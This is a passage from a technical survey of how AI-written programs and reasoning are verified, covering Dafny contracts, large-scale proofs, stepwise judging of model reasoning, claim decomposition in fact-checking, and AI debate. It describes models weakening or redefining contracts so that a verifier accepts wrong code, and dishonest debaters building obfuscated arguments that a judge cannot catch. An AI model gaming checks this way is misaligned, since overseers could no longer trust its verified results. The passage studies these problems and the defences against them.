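Breen and colleagues also made a harder test from 250 competition problems that required a model to write both the program and its proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt. AxDafny, with up to 20 attempts, solved 56.4%, including 28% of the hardest problems. But both tests supplied the main contracts. AxDafny could add contracts for helper functions it wrote, which is a form of interface writing, but nobody measured how well it did that. No DafnyCOMP result seems to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026, so the old scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

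### Contracts that leave something out

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a program can pass every check and still be wrong if its contract is too weak. The contract of MakeSlots requires only that the list has at most *n* slots, so a version that always returned an empty list would pass. A model that must satisfy the verifier might therefore weaken a contract to get its program accepted. To prevent this, AxDafny rejects any file that drops part of the original contract or contains a command that makes Dafny accept something without proof. A second model then checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the contract so that it is always true.

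Weak contracts also arise by accident. When Breen and colleagues translated their 250 competition problems into Dafny, Dafny accepted all 250 contracts as well-formed, but a reviewing model flagged 14 of them (5.6%) as needing a correction to their meaning.

Test cases can catch some of these mistakes. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes contracts for ordinary code and the verifier has to prove the programmer's test cases. For example, a test might require that DigitSum(25) equals 7. A verifier that uses only the contract "0 ≤ result ≤ *n*" can't prove this, because the contract also allows 8, so the failed proof shows that the contract is too weak. Running the test wouldn't show this, because the code does return 7. The method depends on the tests covering the behaviour that matters.

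Breen and colleagues found a more systematic omission: the contracts didn't mention running time or memory use. They translated AxDafny's verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Only 38 of the 127 passed. The rest took too long or used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The translation into Python caused part of the slowness, but the models had also chosen programs that were easy to verify rather than fast.

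Running time is a hidden quantity in these programs, and it is hard to split up. If each of ten functions takes a fifth of a second, each may seem fast enough to the judge checking it, but the program takes two seconds. A contract can include a time limit, but someone has to divide the program's total among the functions before anyone checks them.

### One contract for 123 libraries

Some useful contracts are so general that few people need to write them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Many of these libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. The project automatically turned these tests into formal statements. EconoTimes'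 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A proof covers all of those inputs, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions. While trying to construct the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let some inputs overflow a buffer.

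The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its developers verified by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Claude's proofs have about 33 lines per machine instruction, but a line of C usually becomes several instructions, and the seL4 proof established much more. It showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash.

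The project therefore shows that models can now write proofs on a large scale, but it only partly answers the question DafnyCOMP raised about writing contracts. The contract "never crashes" is the same for every library and doesn't specify what the library should compute. Claude presumably had to invent many intermediate statements for proofs this long. Rocq checked how those statements were used, so a bad one could waste effort but could not make the final theorem false. For one program, the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib, Claude did prove that the code matches a full description of its behaviour, which already existed as a published internet standard.

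Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in verification has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with these choices, but the results from Dafny suggest the same shift.

The libraries also interface with the machine they run on, and the proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and linked to musl, a small standard library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, cites the project's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, glibc. The proofs would not cover a bug that appears only in that combination.

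Leip's team has started to verify programs in the more common setting. One of its examples involves strcmp, a function in both standard libraries that compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version in musl has 14 instructions and four jumps. The glibc version that the team had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised for one family of processors, and it is far harder to check. But a proof about a function that calls strcmp needs only strcmp's contract, so it can treat the two versions alike once each has been verified. Leip's theorem still depends on assumptions about the environment, including a specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory.

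### Summaries in ordinary language

Writing contracts in a formal language is laborious, so a model might instead write them in English and check the code against them itself. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tried this with a system called NLForge, which looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary program finds the functions and records which ones call which.
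2. Starting with functions that call no others, a model summarises the memory each function creates, frees and fills in, and what its callers must guarantee. One such condition is that a pointer "must not have been previously freed".
3. The model checks each function's code, using the summaries of the functions it calls in place of their code.

Li and Song compared this with a holistic check, in which the same model read the whole program at once. They used three models and three groups of tasks from a software verification competition. The Juliet tests are short artificial programs that mostly contain one known type of error. The data-structure programs build linked lists and similar structures in memory, and the control-flow programs include code from real device drivers and security software. The paper defines "positive" inconsistently, but its scoring implies that a positive is a reported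 bug, so a false positive is a false alarm.

| Tasks | Model | False alarms: whole program | False alarms: by function | Missed bugs: whole program | Missed bugs: by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Juliet | Qwen3.5-27B | 63 | 137 | 44 | 31 |
| Juliet | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 | 183 | 4 | 25 |
| Data structures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 110 | 206 | 13 | 6 |
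| Data structures | Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 139 | 130 | 57 |
| Data structures | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 176 | 177 | 26 | 65 |
| Control flow | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Control flow | Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 1 | 44 | 9 |
| Control flow | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4 | 35 | 23 |

On the Juliet tests, checking by function cut Sonnet's false alarms by more than a third but more than doubled those of Qwen, a much smaller model. Across all the rows, missed bugs fell from 301 to 216 and false alarms rose from 863 to 948, so the total number of wrong verdicts stayed at 1,164 and overall accuracy did not improve. The trade is still worthwhile for someone who would much rather investigate a false alarm than miss a bug.

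The total combines groups with different results. Wrong verdicts fell from 571 to 472 on the Juliet tests and from 96 to 42 on the control-flow programs, but rose from 497 to 650 on the data-structure programs. This is roughly what the narrow-interface hypothesis predicts. In a linked list, many parts of the program can reach the same memory by different routes, so whether one function is safe may depend on the shape of the whole list. A short summary can easily omit that, and Li and Song acknowledge that NLForge doesn't fully handle complicated memory structures. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only about a hundred control-flow programs, the Juliet experiments were still running according to the paper's caption, and nobody measured the dependency graphs.

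NLForge also lacks two of the protections that make contracts reliable in Dafny. Only the model that wrote the summaries checks them, so an incorrect summary can cause errors in the check of every function that relies on it. NLForge also skips calls whose target the program chooses at runtime, unless it has already worked out the target, and each skipped call leaves an edge missing from the dependency graph.

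Conventional verifiers avoid most wrong verdicts by giving no answer when they can't decide. In a larger comparison on the same kinds of task, Sonnet with NLForge missed four bugs and raised 354 false alarms. CPAchecker, a well-established verifier that uses logic instead of a language model, made no mistakes but left 247 programs undecided. Bąba and Chudziak's advice to run exact checks before using a model would make sense here too.

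### Does structure predict the cost of verification?

The best-known theoretical result on program structure comes from Thorup (1998), in *All Structured Programs Have Small Tree Width and Good Register Allocation*. It concerns a program's control-flow graph, in which the nodes are steps and the edges lead from each step to those that can come next. Thorup showed that the treewidth of this graph is at most 6, however long the program is, if the program has no "goto" commands, which jump to an arbitrary place in the code. The limit holds because programmers nest loops and conditions inside each other, and each nested block connects to the rest of the program through only a few entry and exit points.

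In *The Treewidth of Java Programs*, Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle (2002) found that code from Java's standard packages had average treewidths of no more than 2.5. They also showed that Java's labelled "break" and "continue" commands, which leave several loops at once, can in principle produce graphs of any treewidth.

These results help compiler designers, but they can't explain why some software is much harder to verify than other software. If nearly all programs have low treewidth, treewidth can't separate the easy ones from the hard ones. A control-flow graph also shows only the order in which steps can run, while a dependency graph shows which data they share and what one function must assume about another.

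A program with a very simple control-flow graph can be very hard to verify. Take a loop that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. The graph has a handful of nodes and a treewidth of 2. But proving that the loop always stops means proving the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for decades. The junction-tree formula *n* × *k*^(*w* + 1) gives no finite bound here, because the variable can take infinitely many values, so *k* has no limit. Theorists have found many uses for treewidth in verification, and Aiswarya surveys the links between the two fields, but these methods need some way to limit the number of possible values or states.

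Structure might predict more about the automatic solvers inside verifiers. Dafny turns an annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which builds on techniques for SAT, the general form of the 3SAT problem. SAT is NP-hard, but modern solvers handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, and researchers have long suspected that the formulas' structure explains this success.

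*The Effect of Structural Measures and Merges on SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2018) compared several structural measures, including treewidth and community structure, with solving time on nearly 7,000 industrial and artificial formulas. Community structure measures how well the variables divide into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. Both treewidth and community structure correlated with solving time in some categories of formula but not consistently across them.

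The most reliable measure across industrial formulas was a count of overlapping conditions. For example, "A or B or C" and "not A, or B, or D" together imply "B or C or D". Because B appears in both, the result has three parts instead of four, and short conditions help the solver. When the researchers generated random formulas with more of these overlaps and kept most other properties the same, the solver needed much less time to show that unsatisfiable formulas had no solution. The content of the conditions, which a graph of variables does not record, therefore helped predict the solver's work.

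Community structure also has a theoretical weakness, because a formula can look neatly divided overall while hiding one small, extremely hard group of conditions among hundreds of easy ones. To address this, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, repeatedly divided each group into smaller ones so that a densely connected group at any level would show up. A statistical model based on the resulting measures predicted solving time well, and a classifier based on them was very accurate at distinguishing easy industrial formulas from hard random and artificial ones. The classifier's accuracy is limited evidence that the measures capture difficulty, because industrial formulas differ from artificial ones in many other ways. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that no measure had yet been found that both predicts solving time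 across most industrial formulas and is proven to guarantee that formulas scoring well on it are easy.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) provide the best evidence on how much effort it takes people to write proofs, in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from the verification of seL4 and two other large projects. For each lemma, they counted the definitions that its statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Proof length grew roughly with the square of this number, so a statement that depends on twice as many definitions would need a proof about four times as long. Earlier work by the same group had found that effort is roughly proportional to proof length.

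This is the closest that software research has come to measuring whether dependencies predict verification effort, and the result is encouraging for the idea that narrow interfaces save work. If a statement depends on few definitions, a judge can understand it without knowing much about the rest of the system. But Matichuk and colleagues counted definitions and did not measure how they were connected, so the study supports using the number of definitions as a predictor more than using their structure. People wrote all the proofs in a single proof assistant, Isabelle, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same curve fits proofs written by models.

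## Does checking a model's reasoning step by step work?

AI models mostly reason in ordinary prose, which doesn't formally specify what each step assumes and guarantees, and which a proof checker can't verify. Someone has to decide where each step begins and ends, and which earlier steps it relies on. In most tests on mathematics, judging the steps separately caught more errors than reading the whole solution once, but it took several times as much computation and often rejected more correct work. Results for factual claims are mixed.

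### From a solution to a graph

One of the worked examples in *Graph of Verification* concerns Mario, who wants snowshoes for his sled dogs. A model's solution comes down to six statements:

1. Each dog has 4 legs.
2. Mario has 6 dogs.
3. A pair of snowshoes costs $12.
4. The dogs have 6 × 4 = 24 legs.
5. Mario needs 24 pairs.
6. The cost is 24 × $12 = $288.

The first three statements come from the question. Statement 4 relies on statements 1 and 2, statement 5 on statement 4, and statement 6 on statements 3 and 5. A checker can go through the statements in any order, as long as each one comes after those it relies on, and can stop at the first failure. Here it stops at statement 5, which is wrong because a pair of snowshoes covers two legs, so Mario needs only 12 pairs. A model that read the whole solution at once accepted it, but judging one paragraph at a time caught the mistake.

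Whoever sets up such a check must choose how large each piece is and how much of the earlier text the judge sees. A piece can be a single statement or a whole paragraph, and the judge can see everything before it or only the statements it relies on. Small pieces and little context make each check easier, but they depend on someone having correctly identified where each piece starts and ends and which earlier statements it relies on.

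### Sums in a triangle

*Graph of Verification* first tests checking with the smallest pieces and the least context. It uses number triangles, which start with a row of four-digit numbers and add each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number remains. For example, 8129, 1967 and 7829 give 10096 and 9796, which give 19892. A triangle with eight starting numbers requires 28 sums. The test set has 500 generated triangles of each size, and in about half of them one digit was changed in the result of one sum.

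The judges were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The F1 score in the table combines the share of correct triangles that a judge accepted with the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error. A judge must do well on both to score near 100.

| | 2 numbers (1 sum) | 4 numbers (6 sums) | 6 numbers (15 sums) | 8 numbers (28 sums) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, whole triangle | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
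| 72 billion parameters, each sum alone | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, whole triangle | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, each sum alone | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |

The triangle's dependency graph resembles half of a square grid, so its treewidth grows with the number of starting numbers. But the larger model's score on separate sums hardly changed, because every value is written out, as in a formal proof with tangled dependencies.

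The judge of each sum was shown only that sum. If the solution had copied 9796 into the next row as 9976 and then added correctly, every local check would have passed. The researchers planted no errors of this kind, so the test didn't measure whether the steps were consistent with each other. An ordinary program could easily check that by comparing the numbers.

The judge also wrote far more when it checked the sums separately. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it wrote about 2,800 tokens (word fragments) per triangle, compared with about 150 when it read the whole triangle at once. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation, but nobody tested this by making the judge write as much when it read the whole triangle.

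### Paragraphs of a competition solution

ProcessBench is a collection of mathematical solutions written by models, in which people have marked the first wrong paragraph, if any. The problems range from primary-school to olympiad level. The researchers treated each paragraph as one piece because prose is hard to split into single statements. For each paragraph, the judge also saw the question and all the earlier paragraphs.

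On the olympiad problems, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 35.9 to 65.2. (The paper's running text gives 62.2, which is the 72-billion-parameter model's score in the results table.) The judge located the first error in 55% of the flawed solutions, up from 22% when it read them whole, but it accepted 80% of the correct ones, down from 90%.

This gain can't come from sparse dependencies. The judge saw all the earlier text, so the procedure would have been the same if every paragraph had relied on all the ones before it. Checking by paragraph made the judge attend to one paragraph at a time and do more work in total, about 3.6 times as much as checking whole solutions on the school-level problems.

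The prompt for whole solutions already told the judge to check them paragraph by paragraph, but on the school-level problems the judge wrote only about 100 tokens per solution. A stricter prompt might recover some of the benefit with less compute. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes such a prompt, which makes the judge quote a few sentences, examine them, and repeat until it has covered the whole proof.

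The benefit also varied by model. GPT-4.1 nano improved only from 56.8 to 62.0 on the olympiad problems, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 78.6 either way on the school-level ones.

### Finding what each step relies on

Premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC) reduce the context as well. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A model lists each step's premises and checks whether the step follows from them. A graph search then marks every step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong one, which the researchers call an accumulation error. The last line of the snowshoe solution is an example, since 24 × $12 is $288 but the line rests on an earlier wrong step.

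Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with a judge that also checked one step at a time but was given all the earlier steps. With PARC, Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 81.9% on school-level problems, and GPT-4o's rose from 66.5% to 76.5% on competition problems. The largest improvement was on accumulation errors. In flawed solutions to the school-level problems, Llama 70B identified 12% of these errors when given all the earlier steps and 58% with PARC. It also identified more of the original mistakes, 75% compared with 61%, but its accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%.

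The method depends on the model listing the right premises. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step look unjustified. If the missing premise is wrong, the graph search also can't trace the error to the steps that rely on it. On the competition problems, Llama 70B found 97% of the premises and Llama 8B found 82%. If a step has two premises and the misses are independent, the larger model finds both 94% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

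Using PARC lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on these problems from 60.2% to 54.9%, and its accuracy on fully correct solutions from 91% to 51%. Bad premises probably explain part of this, but the model may also be a poor judge of isolated steps, and the experiments don't separate the two. For three larger models, replacing their own premises with reference ones never raised accuracy by more than 3.5 points, so extracting premises wasn't their main problem.

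Splitting up premise extraction gave mixed results. When GPT-4o considered each pair of steps separately, it often marked indirect dependencies as direct ones. In solutions with planted errors, it found 79% of the premises this way, compared with 95% when it listed all of a step's premises at once.

*Graph of Verification* reports better results than PARC on ProcessBench, with F1 scores of 72.7 versus 66.5 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems. The PARC figures come from the PARC researchers' replies to reviewers, because their code wasn't available. The two studies seem to disagree about whether earlier text helps or distracts, probably because *Graph of Verification* stops at the first error, so all the earlier text given to its judge has already passed. Mukherjee and colleagues also judged the steps after a mistake, so the full text given to their judge often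 contained errors that could mislead it.

Another option is to have a model interpret the language and an ordinary program search the dependency graph. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model records each claim in a conversation and the claims it rests on. If someone withdraws a claim, the program finds everything that relies on it, in less than a microsecond for a conversation of 2,000 turns. The researchers prove that this search is exact, but only for the recorded links. If the model never recorded that a decision rested on some assumption, the program will miss that decision when someone withdraws the assumption.

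### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* describes a way to get a guarantee from an imperfect graph. The method deletes doubtful claims from a solution until the rest is likely to be "coherently factual", meaning that every remaining claim follows from the question, known facts and the claims before it. Deleting a false claim isn't enough if a later claim depends on it. Deleting a true claim can also leave a later one unsupported, for example if the deleted claim gives the second of two slopes and the next line begins "setting these equal".

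The procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into claims and draws a graph of which claims rely on which.
2. GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and a claim that rarely appears in those answers gets a high risk score.
3. For any given risk limit, the method drops every claim above the limit, along with every claim that relies on a dropped one, directly or indirectly.
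4. People judge filtered versions of some example solutions, and the method uses their judgments to set the limit for new ones.

If α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, the guarantee is

P(the filtered solution is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds however bad the graphs are, because the examples used to set the limit have equally bad graphs. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) proves a similar result for scientific text, also without assuming anything about graph quality. The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the examples, and it is an average over questions, so a particular solution may be much less reliable. It also doesn't ensure that anything useful is left, since deleting every claim would satisfy it. The main effect of a poor graph is that the user loses good claims.

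On competition problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The researchers also tried a simple chain, in which each claim relies on the one before it. The chain kept fewer claims at most of the error rates, which is some of the more direct evidence that the actual pattern of dependencies matters. It did better on a second collection of problems, perhaps because each step in those solutions does rely on the previous one.

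The weak point was drawing the graph, which GPT-4o had difficulty doing for long solutions with many claims. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical, probably because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another.

### True facts in a misleading order

Checking the facts in a text one at a time can miss a misleading story even when the facts don't follow from one another, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) show in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In one of their examples, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A second version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame onto Amy even though every fact is true.

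The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with several misleading versions. GPT-4o-mini divided each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. In the hardest versions, only 5% to 15% of the pairs of events are out of order. For a story with ten events, that is three to six of the 45 pairs.

The researchers measured how well different checkers ranked the true summaries above the misleading ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect checker scores 100. FactScore, which checks facts one at a time, scored 50.5 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The same model scored 64.2 when it read the whole text, so it detected some of the misleading summaries but missed many.

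The order of events is part of what the text conveys, but it doesn't appear in any single fact, so no local check can catch a mistake in it. Zheng and colleagues therefore built DoveScore, which adds a check of how the facts fit together. It separates events from facts that have no place in a sequence, such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks each one against the source and then compares the order of the events in the two texts:

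score = *p* × (share of events that are true) × (share of event pairs in the right order) + (1 − *p*) × (share of other facts that are true),

where *p* is the proportion of facts that are events. If a story consists of three true events and puts the last one first, two of the three pairs are out of order, and the score falls from 1 to 1/3.

DoveScore reached 65.3 with GPT-4o-mini, far above FactScore and slightly above the same model reading whole texts. On the hardest stories it scored 57.9, slightly below the 58.6 for whole-text reading. With the extra check, DoveScore therefore did about as well as whole-text reading, but the check covers only one kind of connection between facts, their order. A text could still mislead by wrongly joining two true facts with "because" or "despite", even if they are in the right order.

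### When splitting a claim helps fact-checkers

Splitting can still help when a claim contains several assertions. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a model that judges the claim as a whole may let the support outweigh the contradiction. Judging the parts separately exposes the false one, but this only helps if the aggregator rejects the claim when any part is refuted. Under a majority vote, the two true parts would outvote the false one, and the claim would be accepted. *CREDENCE* describes its rule both ways, so it isn't clear which version produced its results.

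Experiments haven't shown a consistent benefit. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking claims piece by piece barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, investigated why the results conflict. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had people label each sub-claim and pick out the sentences that settled it. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether the original claims were true. Here F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well it identified both true and false claims.

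| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Sub-claims, human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Sub-claims, human verdicts, only the evidence for each | 0.63 |
| Sub-claims, no verdicts, only the evidence for each | 0.55 |
| Sub-claims, the model's own verdicts, only the evidence for each | 0.60 |
| Sub-claims, the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

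Splitting a claim into sub-claims helped most when people had matched the evidence to each sub-claim and supplied the verdicts, which is most of a checker's work. Splitting made results considerably worse when the same evidence was repeated for each sub-claim and the model supplied its own verdicts, as is usual in practice. On a larger collection of claims from many fields, splitting without verdicts or matched evidence lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

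Even with human verdicts on every sub-claim, the score reached only 0.63. If a claim were true exactly when all its sub-claims were, combining those verdicts should have been easy. Either the model combined them badly or the labels for the sub-claims were inconsistent with those for the whole claims. The second explanation is plausible because people labelled the sub-claims using only articles from within two days of each event.

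Pieces of the same text may also need different kinds of check. Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025), in *HalluTree*, separated claims that a checker can look up in a source from claims that it has to infer from several passages. Their system averaged 74.6% accuracy on five collections of summaries and claims, but 67.2% when it treated every claim as something to look up. A small model trained for fact-checking reached 76.1% without building a tree of claims, although its verdicts are harder to audit.

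None of these studies offers a soundness argument like those for lemmas and contracts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. The survey's more encouraging examples involve arithmetic. One system, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

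### Stronger models and harder proofs

Most of these experiments used models that are now small or old. Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), tests stronger ones on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. At finding the first error, a 72-billion-parameter checker scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weak checkers mostly failed by accepting nearly every step.

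GPT-5 was the best judge. Its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps averaged 86.5%, but a similar average for finding the first error was only 70.6%. The "all must pass" rule is strict. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

This benchmark counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so a purely local judge would do badly on it. To label such steps correctly, a judge needs either the earlier text or a graph like PARC's.

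GPT-5's results also suggest that errors accumulate more slowly than in the tutoring example, where independent errors led a judge to reject a third of flawless analyses. The solutions average about nine steps. Based on its scores on single steps, GPT-5 would have accepted at most about 60% of correct solutions of that length if its errors had been independent. Its scores on whole solutions imply that it accepted at least 85%. Its false alarms must therefore cluster in a few solutions, perhaps because it read each solution whole before labelling the steps.

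*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compares checking a proof as a whole with checking it step by step, using 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them flawed. The stepwise judge must write out each step in more detail and list what the step uses from the proof, from the literature and from basic logic. If the judge suspects an error, it looks again before rejecting the step. It can split a step it finds too large, and it accepts the proof only if every step passes.

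The whole-proof judge caught 8 of the 10 flawed proofs, and the stepwise judge caught all 10. The two proofs that only the stepwise judge caught contained false mathematics that looked rigorous and was unfamiliar to the model. The stepwise judge caught them because it had to trace every outside theorem to a source. A difference of two proofs could easily be chance, though, and the stepwise judge also did much more work.

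The stepwise judge failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One proof relied on a certain group being "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, so the judge couldn't verify the step. The whole-proof judge missed the gap. For a specialist the rejection is a false alarm, but it did locate an unstated assumption, which the author could add in one sentence.

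## When can a debate find the faulty step in a long argument?

A judge who checks an argument step by step spends most of the effort on correct steps. In a debate, a second AI system looks for the faulty step, and the judge examines only that one. This can settle a very long argument with very little human effort, but only if the second system can find the error or the conclusion is so well supported that it can't be false unless many steps are false.

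### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, one debater, usually called Alice, answers a question and writes out every step of the working. The other, Bob, either accepts the answer or points to one step and claims it doesn't follow from what it uses. The judge checks that step, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose Alice works out one of the 28-sum number triangles from *Graph of Verification* and gets a sum wrong. Bob names that sum, so the judge does one addition instead of 28. The judge takes the two numbers being added from where Alice first wrote them, so a miscopied number also counts as an error.

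Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort by the number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that the judge has to read. They call the smallest number that is enough for a given problem its debate query complexity. They treat a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob has named, then that gate's output and its two inputs. This gives the bound

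queries ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

For a computation with a million gates, naming one gate takes 20 bits, so the judge needs 23 queries.

The method works because the final answer must be correct if every gate's value follows from its inputs. So if Alice's answer is false, Bob can name a faulty gate. If her working is correct, any gate he names will pass the check.

The bound depends only on the number of gates, so a tangled circuit takes no more queries than a chain with the same number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a method whose query count depends on the circuit's shape. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow. This takes one query more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path. A million gates take about 21 queries if they are arranged like a knockout tournament and 1,000,001 if they form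 a chain.

The judge can't use many fewer queries than cross-examination requires. If every one of *n* input bits can affect the answer, the judge needs at least log₂ *n* queries, or about 20 for a million bits, and choosing queries at random saves at most about three. The main theorem extends the method to problems that might take exponentially long to solve but need only a moderate amount of memory. The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. That seems too low in general, because the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit needed to judge the debate. For a circuit with *n*³ gates, the upper bound is 63 queries, which is still very few.

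In the million-gate example, the judge uses 20 of the 23 queries only to learn where to look. Bob has to find the error, and the theorem assumes that both debaters are all-powerful and ignores the effort of writing out a million values. A real Bob could easily recompute a million gates, but many arguments are far too long for Alice to write out or for Bob to read.

### Obfuscated arguments

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can expand only the part in dispute. In recursive debate, Alice supports the main claim with a few sub-claims, Bob picks one to challenge, and Alice supports that one with further sub-claims. They repeat this until the judge can settle the current claim directly. With ten sub-claims per claim and ten rounds, the full argument has ten billion claims at the bottom, but the debate reaches only one of them. Bob therefore has to pick a false sub-claim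 every time.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges on physics problems. Early on, debaters with the wrong answer could win by being evasive or by changing what their words meant, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, their term for long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. A dishonest debater could often build one, and Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

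An example adapted from theirs uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits the candidates up to there into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the two sub-claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, so he has to guess which range to challenge. Alice then splits that range in two, and so on. About a thousand correct choices in a row would lead to the factor, so if Bob could reliably make them, he could break the encryption that relies on such numbers.

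Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because it looks nothing like an ordinary proof. Their general recipe is harder to recognise. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice finds a related statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is wrong. If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because F is false. Alice can then defend each claim in a similar way with another uncertain statement. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims with a single error, and a judge who checks one at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time.

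A sound argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. Suppose Alice makes 1,024 true claims, all of them necessary for her conclusion. A dishonest Bob can object that one of them must be wrong without being able to say which, and an honest Bob would make the same objection to an obfuscated argument. In both cases, nearly every claim the judge checks is correct. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

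Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking claims at random would expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its claims are false. Later researchers developed protocols for both kinds of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

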